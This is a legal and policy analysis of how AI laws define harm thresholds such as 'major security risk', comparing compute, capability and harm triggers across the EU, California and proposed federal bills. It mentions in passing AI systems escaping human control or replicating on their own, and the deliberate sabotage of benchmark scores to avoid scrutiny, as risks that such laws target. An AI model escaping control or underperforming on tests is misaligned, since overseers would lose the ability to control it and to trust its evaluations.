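# Defining "major security risk" in AI statutes: from vague phrases to measurable thresholds

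## What does a harm threshold do in an AI law?

A harm threshold is the size of harm, actual or potential, at which a legal duty or power begins. Safety law needs such thresholds so that low-risk products, such as kettles, don't have to go through the same checks as nuclear reactors. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how regulators of nuclear plants, ships, aircraft and spacecraft already use numerical limits on risk.

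Since 2024, the European Union, California and New York have enacted rules for frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models and those close to them. The American laws deal mainly with rare and very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or escaping its operators' control. Almost any model could contribute to some harm, so drafters have to specify how much harm counts. Some use an adjective, such as "major", "catastrophic" or "systemic", and others use a number.

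The choice of threshold matters because much of the remaining disagreement is about it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, international and company frameworks by the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found broad agreement that developers should write and publish a safety framework, assess the risks and reduce them. The frameworks differ on which models, which risks and how much harm should trigger those duties.

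### Four things a law can measure

A legislature concerned about large harms can base a law's trigger on the harm itself or on something easier to measure that tends to accompany harm.

A harm threshold defines a major risk by the damage it could cause. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier models, concerns risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A harm threshold is the measure closest to what legislators care about, but it is also the hardest to apply to an unreleased model.

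A capability threshold describes something the model can do, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. The large developers use such thresholds in their own safety policies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all require stronger security and deployment controls as capability rises. The EU's AI Act also has a capability test, but it is a relative one. A general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under that wording, a model can drop out of the class because competitors overtook it, without becoming any less dangerous.

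A compute threshold is based on the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions or multiplications, used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set its reporting threshold at 10^26. Policy papers, including one from CSIS and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sometimes misdescribe these totals as operations per second. That unit measures a computer's speed, so a statute with the same error would regulate fast computers instead of large models.

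SB 53 uses a revenue threshold, placing extra duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain in *Beyond FLOPs*. Revenue is a fair guide to which companies can afford a compliance department, but it gives no information about the model. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may also pose significant catastrophic risk, and it left them to later legislation.

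Koessler and colleagues treat training compute as a rough guide to capability, and capability as a rough guide to risk, which they define as the likelihood and severity of harm taken together. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure, but it tracks risk less closely than capability does. They would therefore use compute as an initial filter and capability as the main trigger for safety measures. Direct estimates of risk would be the ideal trigger, but in 2024 they judged such estimates too unreliable and wanted to use them mostly to help set capability thresholds.

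A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model and catch a harmless one. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, can produce strong capabilities with a fraction of the computation, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add, without naming a developer that has done so, that developers might stop training just short of the threshold and ship worse models as a result. Capability thresholds are also incomplete, because the damage a model does depends on how many malicious people can access it, how skilled they are, and how well society has prepared. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues that existing thresholds set out what developers should do as capability rises but offer little on who downstream may obtain that capability.

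### What the threshold switches on

The best measure depends on the threshold's purpose. Drafters use thresholds for at least six purposes, and wording that serves one can defeat another.

A developer has to know whether a law covers it before it spends money on a training run, so the test for coverage must rest on facts available by then. Compute meets this requirement, unlike a casualty figure, because developers can forecast it before training and measure it afterwards. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn are critical of FLOPs but still want a bright line for coverage, arguing that a multi-part qualitative test would create too much uncertainty.

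A duty to assess risk should have a threshold that is easy to meet, such as "could contribute to", and should cover many kinds of harm, because its purpose is to make someone look for dangers that nobody has established yet. A false alarm takes up only some staff time. A law that required an assessment only for models likely to kill 50 people would be circular, because the assessment is how anyone would find out which models those are.

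CSIS found that reporting deadlines range from 72 hours in New York's RAISE Act to schedules graded by severity in California and in the EU's code of practice. Three days after an intrusion, nobody knows the total damage, and people may still be dying. The trigger for reporting therefore has to be something an engineer can recognise on the day, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), with the size of the harm left for a later report.

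A ban on release is a heavy burden to impose based on a prediction, so its threshold needs to include a probability, or at least a capability line that stands in for one, and take the developer's safeguards into account. Otherwise the ban covers every model that somebody can imagine causing a disaster. Koessler and colleagues criticised the companies' 2024 policies on these grounds. Most of the policies considered whether a capability might lead to large-scale harm, but not how likely that was. This can produce lines that are too strict, since attackers may lack access and defences may hold.

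The Center for AI Policy's model bills of 2024 and 2025 use the phrase "major security risk" as the trigger for emergency orders. Officials issuing these orders must act within hours on partial evidence, so the wording has to specify how sure they must be, how close the danger must be, and when the order lapses. Requiring an exact number of deaths would mostly give the developer's lawyers a figure to dispute during the emergency. Legislators have generally been reluctant to adopt drastic measures. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York kept the shutdown duty from California's vetoed SB 1047.

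An exact numerical threshold is useful when a law penalizes harm done, because a court then needs facts a party can prove, a link between the model and the harm, and wording clear enough that the defendant could have known what would be penalized.

A single rule can set different thresholds for different purposes. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe the US Treasury's rule on American investment in Chinese technology companies, which took effect on January 2, 2025. It prohibited certain transactions involving AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data, a more worrying subject. Above 10^23 operations, it required only a notification.

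### Before the event and after it

A harm threshold such as "more than 50 deaths" can refer to deaths that have happened or to deaths that might. In a penalty clause, it refers to deaths that have happened, so someone must count them and a court must decide whether the model contributed. A difference of one death can decide the case. A ban on release requires a forecast, and no method of estimating harm from an AI model is nearly precise enough to distinguish 50 deaths from 51. Assessors can still use the threshold to choose which scenarios to examine. They would include an engineered pandemic but exclude a chatbot that gives one person bad medical advice.

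Forecasts are also hard to prove wrong. Koessler and colleagues imagine a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor will acquire a biological weapon with the help of its system. A year without an attack would not show whether that estimate was right or a hundred times too low.

A "0.01% increase in risk" can mean two things. If it means 0.01 percentage points, releasing an AI model adds one chance in 10,000 of the harm. If it means 0.01% of an existing risk of, say, 1%, the release adds one chance in a million. Suppose the harm is an attack with a weapon that would kill 10,000 people. On the larger reading, the release adds one expected death, which is far below a threshold of 50, but the attack itself would kill far more than 50. A clause about "a risk of more than 50 deaths" that gives no probability leaves unclear whether the threshold applies to expected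 deaths or to the deaths the event would cause.

Who estimates the harm matters more before a disaster than after one, because the developer then knows the most about the model and has the most to lose from a high estimate. After a disaster, coroners and insurers will produce figures regardless of what the developer wants. Koessler and colleagues count the incentive to produce artificially low numbers among the main objections to thresholds that rely on advance estimates.

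### The parts of a clause

The following clause is invented, but its ingredients are typical:

> No developer shall release a frontier model if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the model has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of materially contributing, within a year of release, to more than 100 deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack, not counting deaths that result from information already available to the public.

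| Words in the clause | Part | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| "more than 100 people" | Size of harm | At 10, ordinary crimes start to qualify; at 10,000, little short of a pandemic does. |
| "deaths" | Kind of harm | A blackout that costs $50 billion and kills 20 people falls outside. |
| "at least a 1 in 1,000 chance [...] within a year" | Probability | Without it, any disaster that someone can describe is enough. |
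| "materially contribute to" | Causal link | "Directly cause" would excuse most developers, since a human attacker usually stands between the model and the victims. |
| "by means of a biological weapon or a cyberattack" | Route | A model that helps to make nerve gas is outside the clause, however many people die. |
| "not counting deaths that result from information already available" | Exclusion | Developers do not answer for what a library would have supplied. |
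| "the Secretary of Commerce determines" | Who decides | The developer, an outside auditor or a judge could read the same words and come out elsewhere. |

Public debate tends to focus on the size of the harm, perhaps because it is the easiest part of the threshold to put in a headline. But changes to the other parts can offset a lower figure. A legislator who lowers the figure from 100 deaths to 10, and in exchange accepts "directly cause" in place of "materially contribute to", may end up with a law that covers fewer models than the original.

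Although the clause contains numbers, parts of it still require judgment, such as how much help counts as a material contribution.

### Rules, standards and the rare catastrophe

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule fixes its content in advance, like a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, while a standard, like "drive at a reasonable speed," leaves the content for someone to judge case by case. "More than 100 people" is a rule and "materially contribute to" is a standard, and both can appear in the same sentence.

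Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) is the classic economic account of when to use a rule and when to use a standard. It distinguishes the two by timing, with lawmakers giving a rule its content before people act and an adjudicator giving a standard its content afterwards. The distinction doesn't depend on how detailed the text is, so a page-long list of factors for a judge to weigh is still a standard. Rules usually cost more to create because lawmakers have to do the research up front. Standards usually cost more to use, both for people trying to work out what they may do and for the court that later applies the law to their conduct.

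It follows that frequency of use decides which is cheaper. Say a rule costs *R* to write and *r* each time someone applies it, while a standard costs *S* to write and *s* to apply, with *R* larger than *S* and *s* larger than *r*. Over *n* uses the rule is the better buy when

*n* × (*s* − *r*) > *R* − *S*.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that a rule costs $5 million to write and $10,000 per use, while a standard costs $500,000 to write and $100,000 per use. The rule costs $4.5 million more to write but saves $90,000 per use, so it breaks even after 50 uses, which a traffic code reaches within hours.

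This analysis is hard to apply to catastrophes, partly because the answer depends on which use of the threshold one counts. Findings of catastrophic harm should be very rare, perhaps one in a generation, which points towards a standard. But forecasts are common, because every frontier developer has to consult the threshold before every major release, and that points towards a rule.

Standards normally become clearer as courts decide cases, but a threshold for catastrophe may have no decided cases until the catastrophe it was meant to prevent has happened. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can cheaply find out what it requires. That matters a great deal when a judgment after the event comes too late to help anyone. A few million dollars in drafting and legal fees is also very little compared with thousands of deaths, so how often the law applies no longer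 decides the choice between a rule and a standard. The choice depends more on whether the threshold covers the right cases, which Kaplow's framework can take into account because he also considers rules that cover too much or too little.

A serious counterargument is that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) advises policymakers to start mainly with high-level principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to supervise closely how developers comply, and to move towards specific rules over time. It bases this advice on stated assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators lack expertise. It acknowledges that a more rules-heavy approach may be better if those assumptions are wrong.

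This argument is persuasive about what developers should have to do, but much less so as an objection to setting a number for the size of harm. A legislature needs technical knowledge to prescribe a test for dangerous capabilities, but almost none to decide that 100 deaths are too many, which is a value judgement that legislators are there to make. Schuett and colleagues say that the right degree of specificity can vary from one requirement to the next, so a law can fix the size of harm by rule and leave the precautions to a standard. The probability and the causal link are harder to fix in advance, because applying them takes knowledge of how models behave and how attackers use them, and a legislature without that knowledge would have to guess at a precise figure.

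## Where does "major security risk" come from, and what does it leave open?

"Major security risk" as a trigger in AI legislation comes from the Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a model bill, which is draft legislation that an outside group writes in the hope that a legislator will take it up. The Center, a small advocacy group that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws, matched the bill to one part of a 284-page action plan by the company Gladstone AI. When it announced the bill on April 9, 2024, the Center for AI Policy (2024) argued that private AI companies lack the right incentives to deal with the risks themselves and that the government must be ready to intervene quickly in an emergency. No member of Congress had sponsored the bill then. A second version, the Responsible AI Act, followed in April 2025, and neither version is law.

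The 2024 bill would create a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, under an Administrator whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. Much of the agency's power depends on the phrase "major security risk". The phrase determines which tier an AI system falls into and when new rules can skip a waiting period, restricts the grounds on which a court can overturn those rules, and helps set how far the government can go in an emergency.

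### What counts as a major security risk?

*RTFB* (Zvi, 2024), a section-by-section commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes many of the bill's clauses in full but no definition of "major security risk". The critics it answers don't quote one either, so the meaning has to come from the clauses that use the phrase. None of the quoted clauses gives a number of deaths or a sum of money.

The most informative one concerns systems that might "substantially accelerate" work on certain threats, with bioweapons, cyberattacks and fully autonomous AI agents as examples. The examples show what worried the drafters, but the words "such as" leave the list open. "Substantially" has no baseline, so a model that shortens a weapons project from ten years to nine might or might not count. The examples also cover a wide range of severity. A cyberattack can mean the theft of a dental office's appointment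 records or a regional power outage, and a fully autonomous agent need not harm anyone.

The Center for AI Policy had much larger disasters in mind. Its *Model Legislation* (2025) page describes the group's expertise as catastrophic risks, which "could kill millions of people or cause civilization to collapse". If a developer read "major" in that sense and an official used SB 53's figure of 50, their thresholds would differ by a factor of at least 20,000, and both could be reading the phrase in good faith.

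Drafters can narrow such a phrase without using numbers. An amendment before the House Rules Committee (2026) defines an AI security risk partly as the potential to "substantially facilitate" efforts to build or use offensive cyber weapons, or nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical ones. It also covers disruption of critical infrastructure that is "reasonably likely" to have a "significant impact" on security. The closed list of weapons and the "reasonably likely" test let a reader rule out some cases, although "substantially" and "significant" are as open-ended as anything in the Center's bill.

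### Four tiers on one phrase

The bill places every AI system in a tier, and each of the definitions that Zvi quotes is built around "major security risks".

| Tier | Definition | Starting test | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-concern | No capabilities "likely to pose" major security risks | Under 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | None |
| Medium-concern | A "small chance" of acquiring a capability that "could pose" them | At least 10^24 FLOP, and not in a higher tier | Registration and monthly tests |
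| High-concern | At least one capability that "could pose" them, or capabilities "at or very near the frontier" | 80% on any of a set of benchmarks | Permits |
| Extremely high-concern | For the agency to write within 12 months | None yet | Deployment rules due within 30 months |

The terms "likely", "small chance" and "could" overlap, though the drafters presumably meant them as steps on a scale. A capability with a 5% chance of leading to a disaster isn't likely to do so, which makes the system low-concern, but it could do so, which makes the same system high-concern. The medium tier covers only systems that don't qualify for a higher tier, but the low tier, as quoted, has no such rule.

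The wording also leaves a gap for a system with a large chance of acquiring a dangerous capability. Such a system doesn't have a "small chance" of acquiring one, and it doesn't meet the first test for the high tier until it has the capability. A judge would probably interpret the text to close this gap, and a drafter could fix it by writing "at least a small chance".

The medium tier poses a harder problem because it combines several uncertainties. The system might acquire a capability, the capability might pose a risk, and a risk is only a chance of harm. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the system has a 5% chance of acquiring the capability, a malicious person then has a 10% chance of getting hold of it, and that person has a 1% chance of succeeding. The chance of a disaster is then 1 in 20,000. Someone who considers each step separately may be worried, while someone who multiplies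 the probabilities may find the total negligible, and the definition gives no basis for deciding who is right.

The high tier has a second route that mostly avoids these difficulties. A system also qualifies if its capabilities match or nearly match the most advanced in existence, on the ground that such systems pose serious dangers nobody fully understands yet. Under that wording, the agency wouldn't have to show that a leading model could help with a weapon. The vagueness of "major security risk" therefore matters less for the largest developers' newest models than for models some way behind them. As with the EU's relative test, a model can fall behind the frontier without becoming any safer, and its tier then depends on the vague phrase again.

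### Using the tiers on the first day

If the bill became law, developers could tell the low tier from the medium one even before the agency wrote any rules, because the bill sets the line at 10^24 FLOP. That is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the one in the 2023 executive order, and Zvi, who supports most of the bill's aims, thought it too low. The line also produces some classifications that look wrong. A weather model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would be medium-concern. A model for designing viruses trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would be low-concern, whatever it could do, because the bill initially deems anything under the line low-concern.

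The developer of a medium-concern system would register its training plan in advance, giving the maximum computation, the location, the system's purpose and its final benchmark scores. Zvi found it strange to ask for scores before training starts. The developer would then test the system every month, and would have to stop training and report to the agency if the system reached 80% on any benchmark listed in the bill.

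The 80% trigger is precise, but it measures the share of test questions a model answers correctly, not the probability or size of any harm. Whether 80% is cautious or reckless depends on the questions. An 80% threshold on a school chemistry test would catch harmless models, while the same threshold on a test of unsolved problems in weapons design would catch dangerous models far too late. A fixed threshold also gives developers an incentive to score just below it. The drafters anticipated this and made it a misdemeanor to deliberately sabotage a benchmark score to escape scrutiny. Zvi would make it a felony because he considers it equivalent to lying on an application.

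The definition is hard to apply to a system that passes all the numerical tests but still seems dangerous. Suppose a chatbot trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is a year behind the frontier and scores 60% on the benchmarks, but outside testers find that it gives a trained chemist some useful help with a nerve agent. If this capability "could pose" a major security risk, the system is high-concern and needs permits. The developer would argue that the help is modest and that a chemist could have found it elsewhere. An official would reply that "could" is a low bar. The wording doesn't settle the dispute, and neither does the 80% trigger, because a system can meet the definition of high-concern without reaching it.

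This matters because the bill makes it a misdemeanor, punishable by six months to a year in jail, to use or improve a frontier model without a permit. The felonies, with sentences of 10 to 25 years, mostly cover people who defy a clear instruction, for example by ignoring an emergency order, training after the agency has refused a permit, or knowingly breaking a permit's conditions. A developer charged with one of these would usually have its obligations in writing from the government. The constitutional doctrine against vague criminal laws would matter most for the misdemeanor, where a developer might have only the phrase "could pose major security risks" to guide it.

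The top tier can't be applied on the first day. The agency would have 12 months to define an "extremely high-concern" system and 30 months to set the requirements for deploying one. The bill lists factors for the agency to consider, including whether developers have a mathematical proof that the system is robustly aligned (it reliably pursues the goals its developers intended) and whether the system is "inherently unable" to help with weapons of mass destruction. Zvi expected the answer to nearly all of these questions to be no for any system powerful enough to belong in the tier. If he is right, the tier amounts to a ban, and Congress would be voting for it without knowing which systems it covers. He complains that the drafters left the threshold undefined, so it could end up far too high or far too low.

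### Permits without a pass mark

A high-concern system would need up to four permits, covering the hardware, the training run, possession of the model's weights and deployment. Each permit would apply to a particular system, and a substantial change would require a new application. A panel of three randomly chosen officials would have 60 days to decide. The applicant could then appeal to a board and after that to the courts.

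The panel would score each application against a list of factors. For deployment, these include evidence that the system is robustly aligned, a plan for shutting it down, the danger that it could survive or replicate on its own, and more direct dangers such as bioweapons and hacking. The bill leaves the agency to decide the weight of each factor and the score needed to pass. The agency would update the criteria at least once a year. It could also require outside audits, limits on computation or liability insurance, and charge a fee that the bill doesn't specify.

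One of the factors is the applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans. Zvi took this to mean that following the rules would not entitle anyone to a permit, and that officials could refuse a newcomer or a company whose owner had annoyed the government. He wanted more of the factors to be hard requirements.

He also recognised the case for discretion. Companies with good lawyers can get around almost any fixed technical rule, so a law that relies only on such rules has to be much stricter than one that relies on judgment to achieve the same safety. But relying on judgment makes the law depend on who is judging. Jules Robins, who read the bill at Zvi's request and was enthusiastic about it, listed its dependence on top officials "embracing the spirit of the assignment" as one of its biggest failings. Robins also worried about systems that a developer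 registers for a narrow purpose but that acquire broad abilities in training.

An exact harm threshold would solve only part of this problem. It would define which disasters the panel should consider, so an official couldn't refuse a permit over a harm that Congress thought too small to matter. It wouldn't determine how much weight to give a shutdown plan or how to judge a reputation. The agency would need to publish a pass mark to settle those questions, and it could do so whether or not the bill specified a number of deaths.

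### Congress and the courts

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he had ever read. He objected most to a section on rulemaking, which he saw as an attempt to get around every check from Congress and the courts. "Major security risk" appears throughout that section.

New federal rules normally wait 60 days before taking effect, to give Congress time to review them. The bill would let the Administrator skip the wait when necessary "to reduce or contain a major security risk". Congress could still pass a resolution disapproving the rule. Ordinarily an agency can't then reissue a rule that is substantially the same, but the bill would treat a rule as different if it changed one material threshold or consequence by at least 20%. If Congress rejected a rule with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the agency could reissue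 it with a threshold of 8 × 10^24. A 20% change is trivial, since the compute thresholds in different laws differ by a factor of ten or a hundred. Zvi defended much of the section but agreed with Chilson that this provision should be deleted.

Another clause concerns the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court has struck down ambitious regulations because it doubted that Congress meant to delegate so much power. The clause states that Congress does mean to delegate the power to mitigate major security risks, using any of the methods in the bill, and that courts should interpret the Act broadly. It leaves open how much power Congress is delegating, because that depends on what counts as a major security risk.

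The phrase matters even more in the clause on judicial review. When the agency tightens a definition or a scoring criterion, a court could overturn the new rule only on "clear and convincing evidence" that the agency had exceeded its authority or that overturning it "will not pose major security risks". Zvi thought these grounds left reasonable room for review. But a developer relying on the second ground would have to prove, to a high standard, the absence of a risk whose size and probability the law doesn't state. If the law specified, say, a 1 in 1,000 chance of 100 deaths, the developer could produce an estimate and experts could dispute it. Without such figures, the agency's lawyers would need only to describe a disaster that the developer couldn't rule out.

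### Emergency orders

The President could declare an emergency over an AI-related risk to national security for up to a year, and Congress would have to agree to any extension. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. It could also take any other action, consistent with the rest of the Act, that the Administrator "deems necessary to protect against an imminent major security risk".

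The one-year limit is the only number in this arrangement. "Imminent" could mean an hour or six months. "Deems" makes the Administrator's own judgment the test, and the quoted wording doesn't specify how confident the Administrator must be.

Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, who was responsible for writing the model legislation, argued for emergency powers in a 2025 post. Some AI disasters would unfold too slowly to need them and others too fast for any government to respond, but in the cases between, a rogue system or reckless developer would need days or weeks to do its damage. Without a plan, officials might hesitate because they don't know what the law allows, or overreact and nationalise the whole industry over a marginal threat. Zvi disliked states of emergency but made a similar argument. He expected a President facing an imminent AI disaster to act with or without a statute,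 and he asked critics to propose something better.

This is a good argument for emergency powers, but it also counts against a vague trigger. Officials who are unsure what the law allows will be nearly as unsure after reading "imminent major security risk", and wording that covers a marginal threat doesn't prevent overreaction to one. Green-Lowe's own description of when the government should act is more useful. He wrote of a system "in the process of causing catastrophic harm or escaping from human control". An engineer can recognise an escape or the theft of a model's weights without estimating casualties.

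The federal FRONTIER Act bill keeps the word "imminent" but combines it with a numerical definition of catastrophic risk. According to a summary from Representative Trahan's office (2026), an independent verifier that finds a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary, who considers an emergency order. The verifier therefore assesses the model against a stated amount of harm before the Secretary decides whether to act.

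### Severability and prior restraint

Most large statutes have a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the law in force if a court finds one part unconstitutional. Under the Center's version, the rest would stay in force unless this would be "counterproductive for the goal of reducing major security risks". If striking out a portion would leave the Act ineffective, the clause directs courts to amend that portion instead, so that it reduces major security risks as far as the Constitution permits.

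The policy analyst Matthew Mittelsteadt said this amounted to declaring that "AI is too scary to follow the constitution". That is an exaggeration, since the clause expressly keeps courts within constitutional limits. Zvi thought the clause sensible, and in one respect weaker than the usual version, because it would let a court strike down more of the law if keeping the rest would do harm. But he conceded that American courts can't normally rewrite statutes, and he wasn't sure Congress could authorise them to.

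If a court held the permit for possessing model weights unconstitutional, under an ordinary severability clause it would remove that permit and leave the other three. Under this clause, it would have to draft a constitutional replacement and predict which wording would best reduce major security risks. Judges have little expertise in such predictions, and they would have no stated measure of major security risk to apply.

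Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the whole proposal an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint means requiring the government's permission before someone may speak or publish. Duffield's one-sentence published comment didn't explain why training or releasing a model should count as speech. Zvi replied mainly that Cato's analysts object to nearly every bill in such terms, which may be true but doesn't show that they are wrong about this one. Better definitions wouldn't satisfy Duffield, because he objects to requiring a permit at all, and that objection would apply equally to a bill that specified the exact number of deaths.

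### The 2025 bill and the power to update

The Center narrowed its proposal considerably in the second version. The Center for AI Policy (2025) said the Responsible AI Act would exempt developers who spend less than $1 billion on training and those who make narrow AI with limited applications. Independent auditors would have to confirm that a system had adequate safeguards against catastrophic outcomes before the developer could get a deployment permit. A new federal office would review the audits and could demand more safeguards. Green-Lowe described this as a more Republican-friendly scheme that relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy.

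The change moves much of the judgment from officials to auditors, but someone still has to decide what counts as catastrophic. If auditors disagree, developers will have a reason to hire the most lenient one, and the federal office will have to set a common definition when it reviews the results.

The 2025 bill does use a number in its rules on lawsuits. According to Green-Lowe, groups of people could sue for compensation if an AI disaster had caused them at least $1 billion in tangible damages. The federal government could sue on the public's behalf when AI models "create major security risks", with no minimum sum. The difference makes some sense, since a figure is easier to set for the private claim, which has to wait for the damage. But a court hearing the government's claim would still have to decide how large a risk must be to count as major.

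One reader criticised the Center's model legislation as too specific, arguing that a statute with compute figures would eventually cover every ordinary model or miss dangerous ones that needed less computation. The Center's director replied that the agency could update the technical definitions. The rulemaking section allows the Administrator to modify any of the bill's technical thresholds so that they continue to "adequately protect against major security risks" as algorithms become more efficient.

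The 2024 version requires the Administrator to review the thresholds for high-concern systems every year and correct any that aren't adequate. This is a good answer to the worry about outdated figures, although it favours updates in one direction. Zvi pointed out that the review should also check whether the thresholds are still necessary.

The reply is weaker as a defence of the phrase itself. The agency is supposed to adjust the thresholds until they protect against major security risks, but in the lower tiers the phrase gets its practical meaning from those thresholds. An Administrator who raised the line from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP and one who lowered it to 10^22 could both claim to be following the statute. Technical thresholds do need updating, because the same capability takes less computation every year. But a disaster that kills 50 people doesn't become less serious when training takes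 less computation, so the need for updates doesn't justify leaving the size of the harm undefined.

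## What do "critical infrastructure", "damage to national security" and "systemic risk" mean in existing law?

Legislators who don't want to specify a number can borrow a phrase from existing law, hoping that agencies or courts have already settled its meaning. American AI bills borrow mainly from critical infrastructure law and the vocabulary of national security, while the EU's AI Act uses its own term, "systemic risk". All three terms have official definitions, but none sets a threshold for deaths, financial losses or the length of an outage.

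### Critical infrastructure

Congress enacted the main American definition of critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001, and it is now at 42 U.S.C. 5195c(e). It covers systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. The assets can be physical or virtual, so both a dam and a payment network can qualify.

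This wording defines a class of assets but not what counts as their failure. To decide whether a power station is critical, an official considers what would follow from losing it completely. The station's status therefore doesn't depend on how serious an actual outage is. An AI statute that penalized "an attack on critical infrastructure" would cover an attack that stopped a vital pipeline for ten minutes, and it might miss a much costlier attack on businesses that nobody considers vital.

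A statement of policy in the same section comes closest to describing failure. The policy is that disruptions should be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect, manageable, and minimally detrimental" to the economy, services and national security. This gives a drafter a useful list of things to measure, such as how often a service fails, for how long and over how wide an area. But Congress didn't specify units for any of them, and the statement doesn't trigger a duty.

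*Critical Infrastructure* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes how officials struggled to turn the definition into a list. The Department of Homeland Security's database grew from 160 key assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks as well as nuclear power plants. San Francisco had entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York had entered subway stations individually. The department's inspector general found many entries whose importance wasn't apparent, and no assurance that the database contained the truly critical assets.

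Poor quality control explains part of this, since no reasonable reading makes a petting zoo vital to the United States. But the statute also gave the officials who had to remove unsuitable entries no threshold to apply. In 2007 Congress required a separate, classified list of assets whose loss would have catastrophic national or regional effects. After 2009 the department compared each nomination with set thresholds for deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation and the effect on national security. By May 2021 the list had 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top level.

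The two lists had different purposes, so better criteria explain only part of the difference in length. Even with thresholds, several states told auditors that they lacked the expertise to model the effects of a complex system failing, and in 2022 the Government Accountability Office reported that the agency running the program and other participants considered the results of little use. An AI developer would face a similar modelling problem if a law required it to predict the damage from an attack that hasn't happened.

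### The section 9 list

Executive Order 13636, *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2013), repeats the 2001 definition, then sets a stricter test for a shorter list. Section 9 covers only systems where a cyber incident "could reasonably" have "catastrophic regional or national effects" on health, safety, the economy or national security. The Department of Homeland Security updates this list every year, according to its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

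The order improves on the statute in some ways. It specifies the kind of event officials should imagine, and "could reasonably" excludes far-fetched chains of events. It also requires "consistent, objective criteria", but leaves the department to write them. The department tells owners confidentially that they are on the list and why, and they can ask it to reconsider.

But section 9 still sorts assets by the worst that an incident could do to them. A bank on the list might suffer a catastrophic attack or a trivial one, and the list doesn't help distinguish the two. The order also bars the department from listing commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services. A frontier model sold as ordinary commercial software presumably couldn't be listed, no matter how many hospitals and banks relied on it.

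Elsewhere Congress has used much weaker words for what looks like the same idea. The Congressional Research Service cites a law on electricity grid emergencies that treats equipment as critical if its loss would "negatively affect" national security, economic security, or public health or safety. Losing almost any large power line would meet that test. The Secretary of Energy has full discretion over how to apply the definition in a declared emergency. A bill that refers to "critical infrastructure" without choosing a definition therefore leaves open whether a loss has to be debilitating or only have some negative effect.

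### Damage to national security

American law has a graded scale of damage to national security in its rules on government secrets. Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009), sets three levels according to the damage that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause".

| Level | Expected result of disclosure |
|---|---|
| Confidential | "damage" |
| Secret | "serious damage" |
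| Top Secret | "exceptionally grave damage" |

The official who classifies a document must be able to "identify or describe" the damage, but doesn't have to measure it. Under an earlier order, the official didn't have to write the description down at the time. A 1995 rule, available on the federal site GovInfo, required only that the official be able to support the decision in writing.

Suppose one leak would expose an informant and another would force the navy to change its submarine patrols. Most officials would probably rank the submarine leak higher, and the scale provides labels for that ranking. But it provides no common unit for comparing the two harms and no threshold between "serious" and "exceptionally grave" damage.

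The system works tolerably well without numbers because many procedures guide how officials apply the adjectives. Only designated officials can make an original decision to classify, and they lose that authority if they miss their yearly training. Agencies write guides so that other staff can follow earlier decisions. People with access to a document can challenge its classification and appeal to an interagency panel. Under the order, an official with significant doubt about whether to classify something must leave it unclassified, and one with significant doubt about the level must choose the lower.

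An AI bill that borrows the phrase "serious damage to national security" from classification rules does not automatically include the training, guides and appeals panel that accompany it there. A drafter could add equivalents, but would need to reconsider the rule for doubtful cases, which favors openness in classification. In a safety law, the drafter might want doubt to favor caution, at least when deciding whether a developer must run a test, and to favor the developer when the government wants to ban a release.

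Mistakes also harm different people. The order applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls, and a classification normally expires after 10 years, or 25 at most. If the government wrongly holds back a company's model for even one year, competitors may have made it obsolete by then.

The order defines damage to national security as harm to the national defense or foreign relations, so the phrase covers different harms from a death count. Theft of a submarine's design could cause exceptionally grave damage without killing anyone. An accident at a chemical plant could kill 200 people and cause no such damage. A bill concerned with both kinds of event needs a separate test for each.

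### Global catastrophic risk

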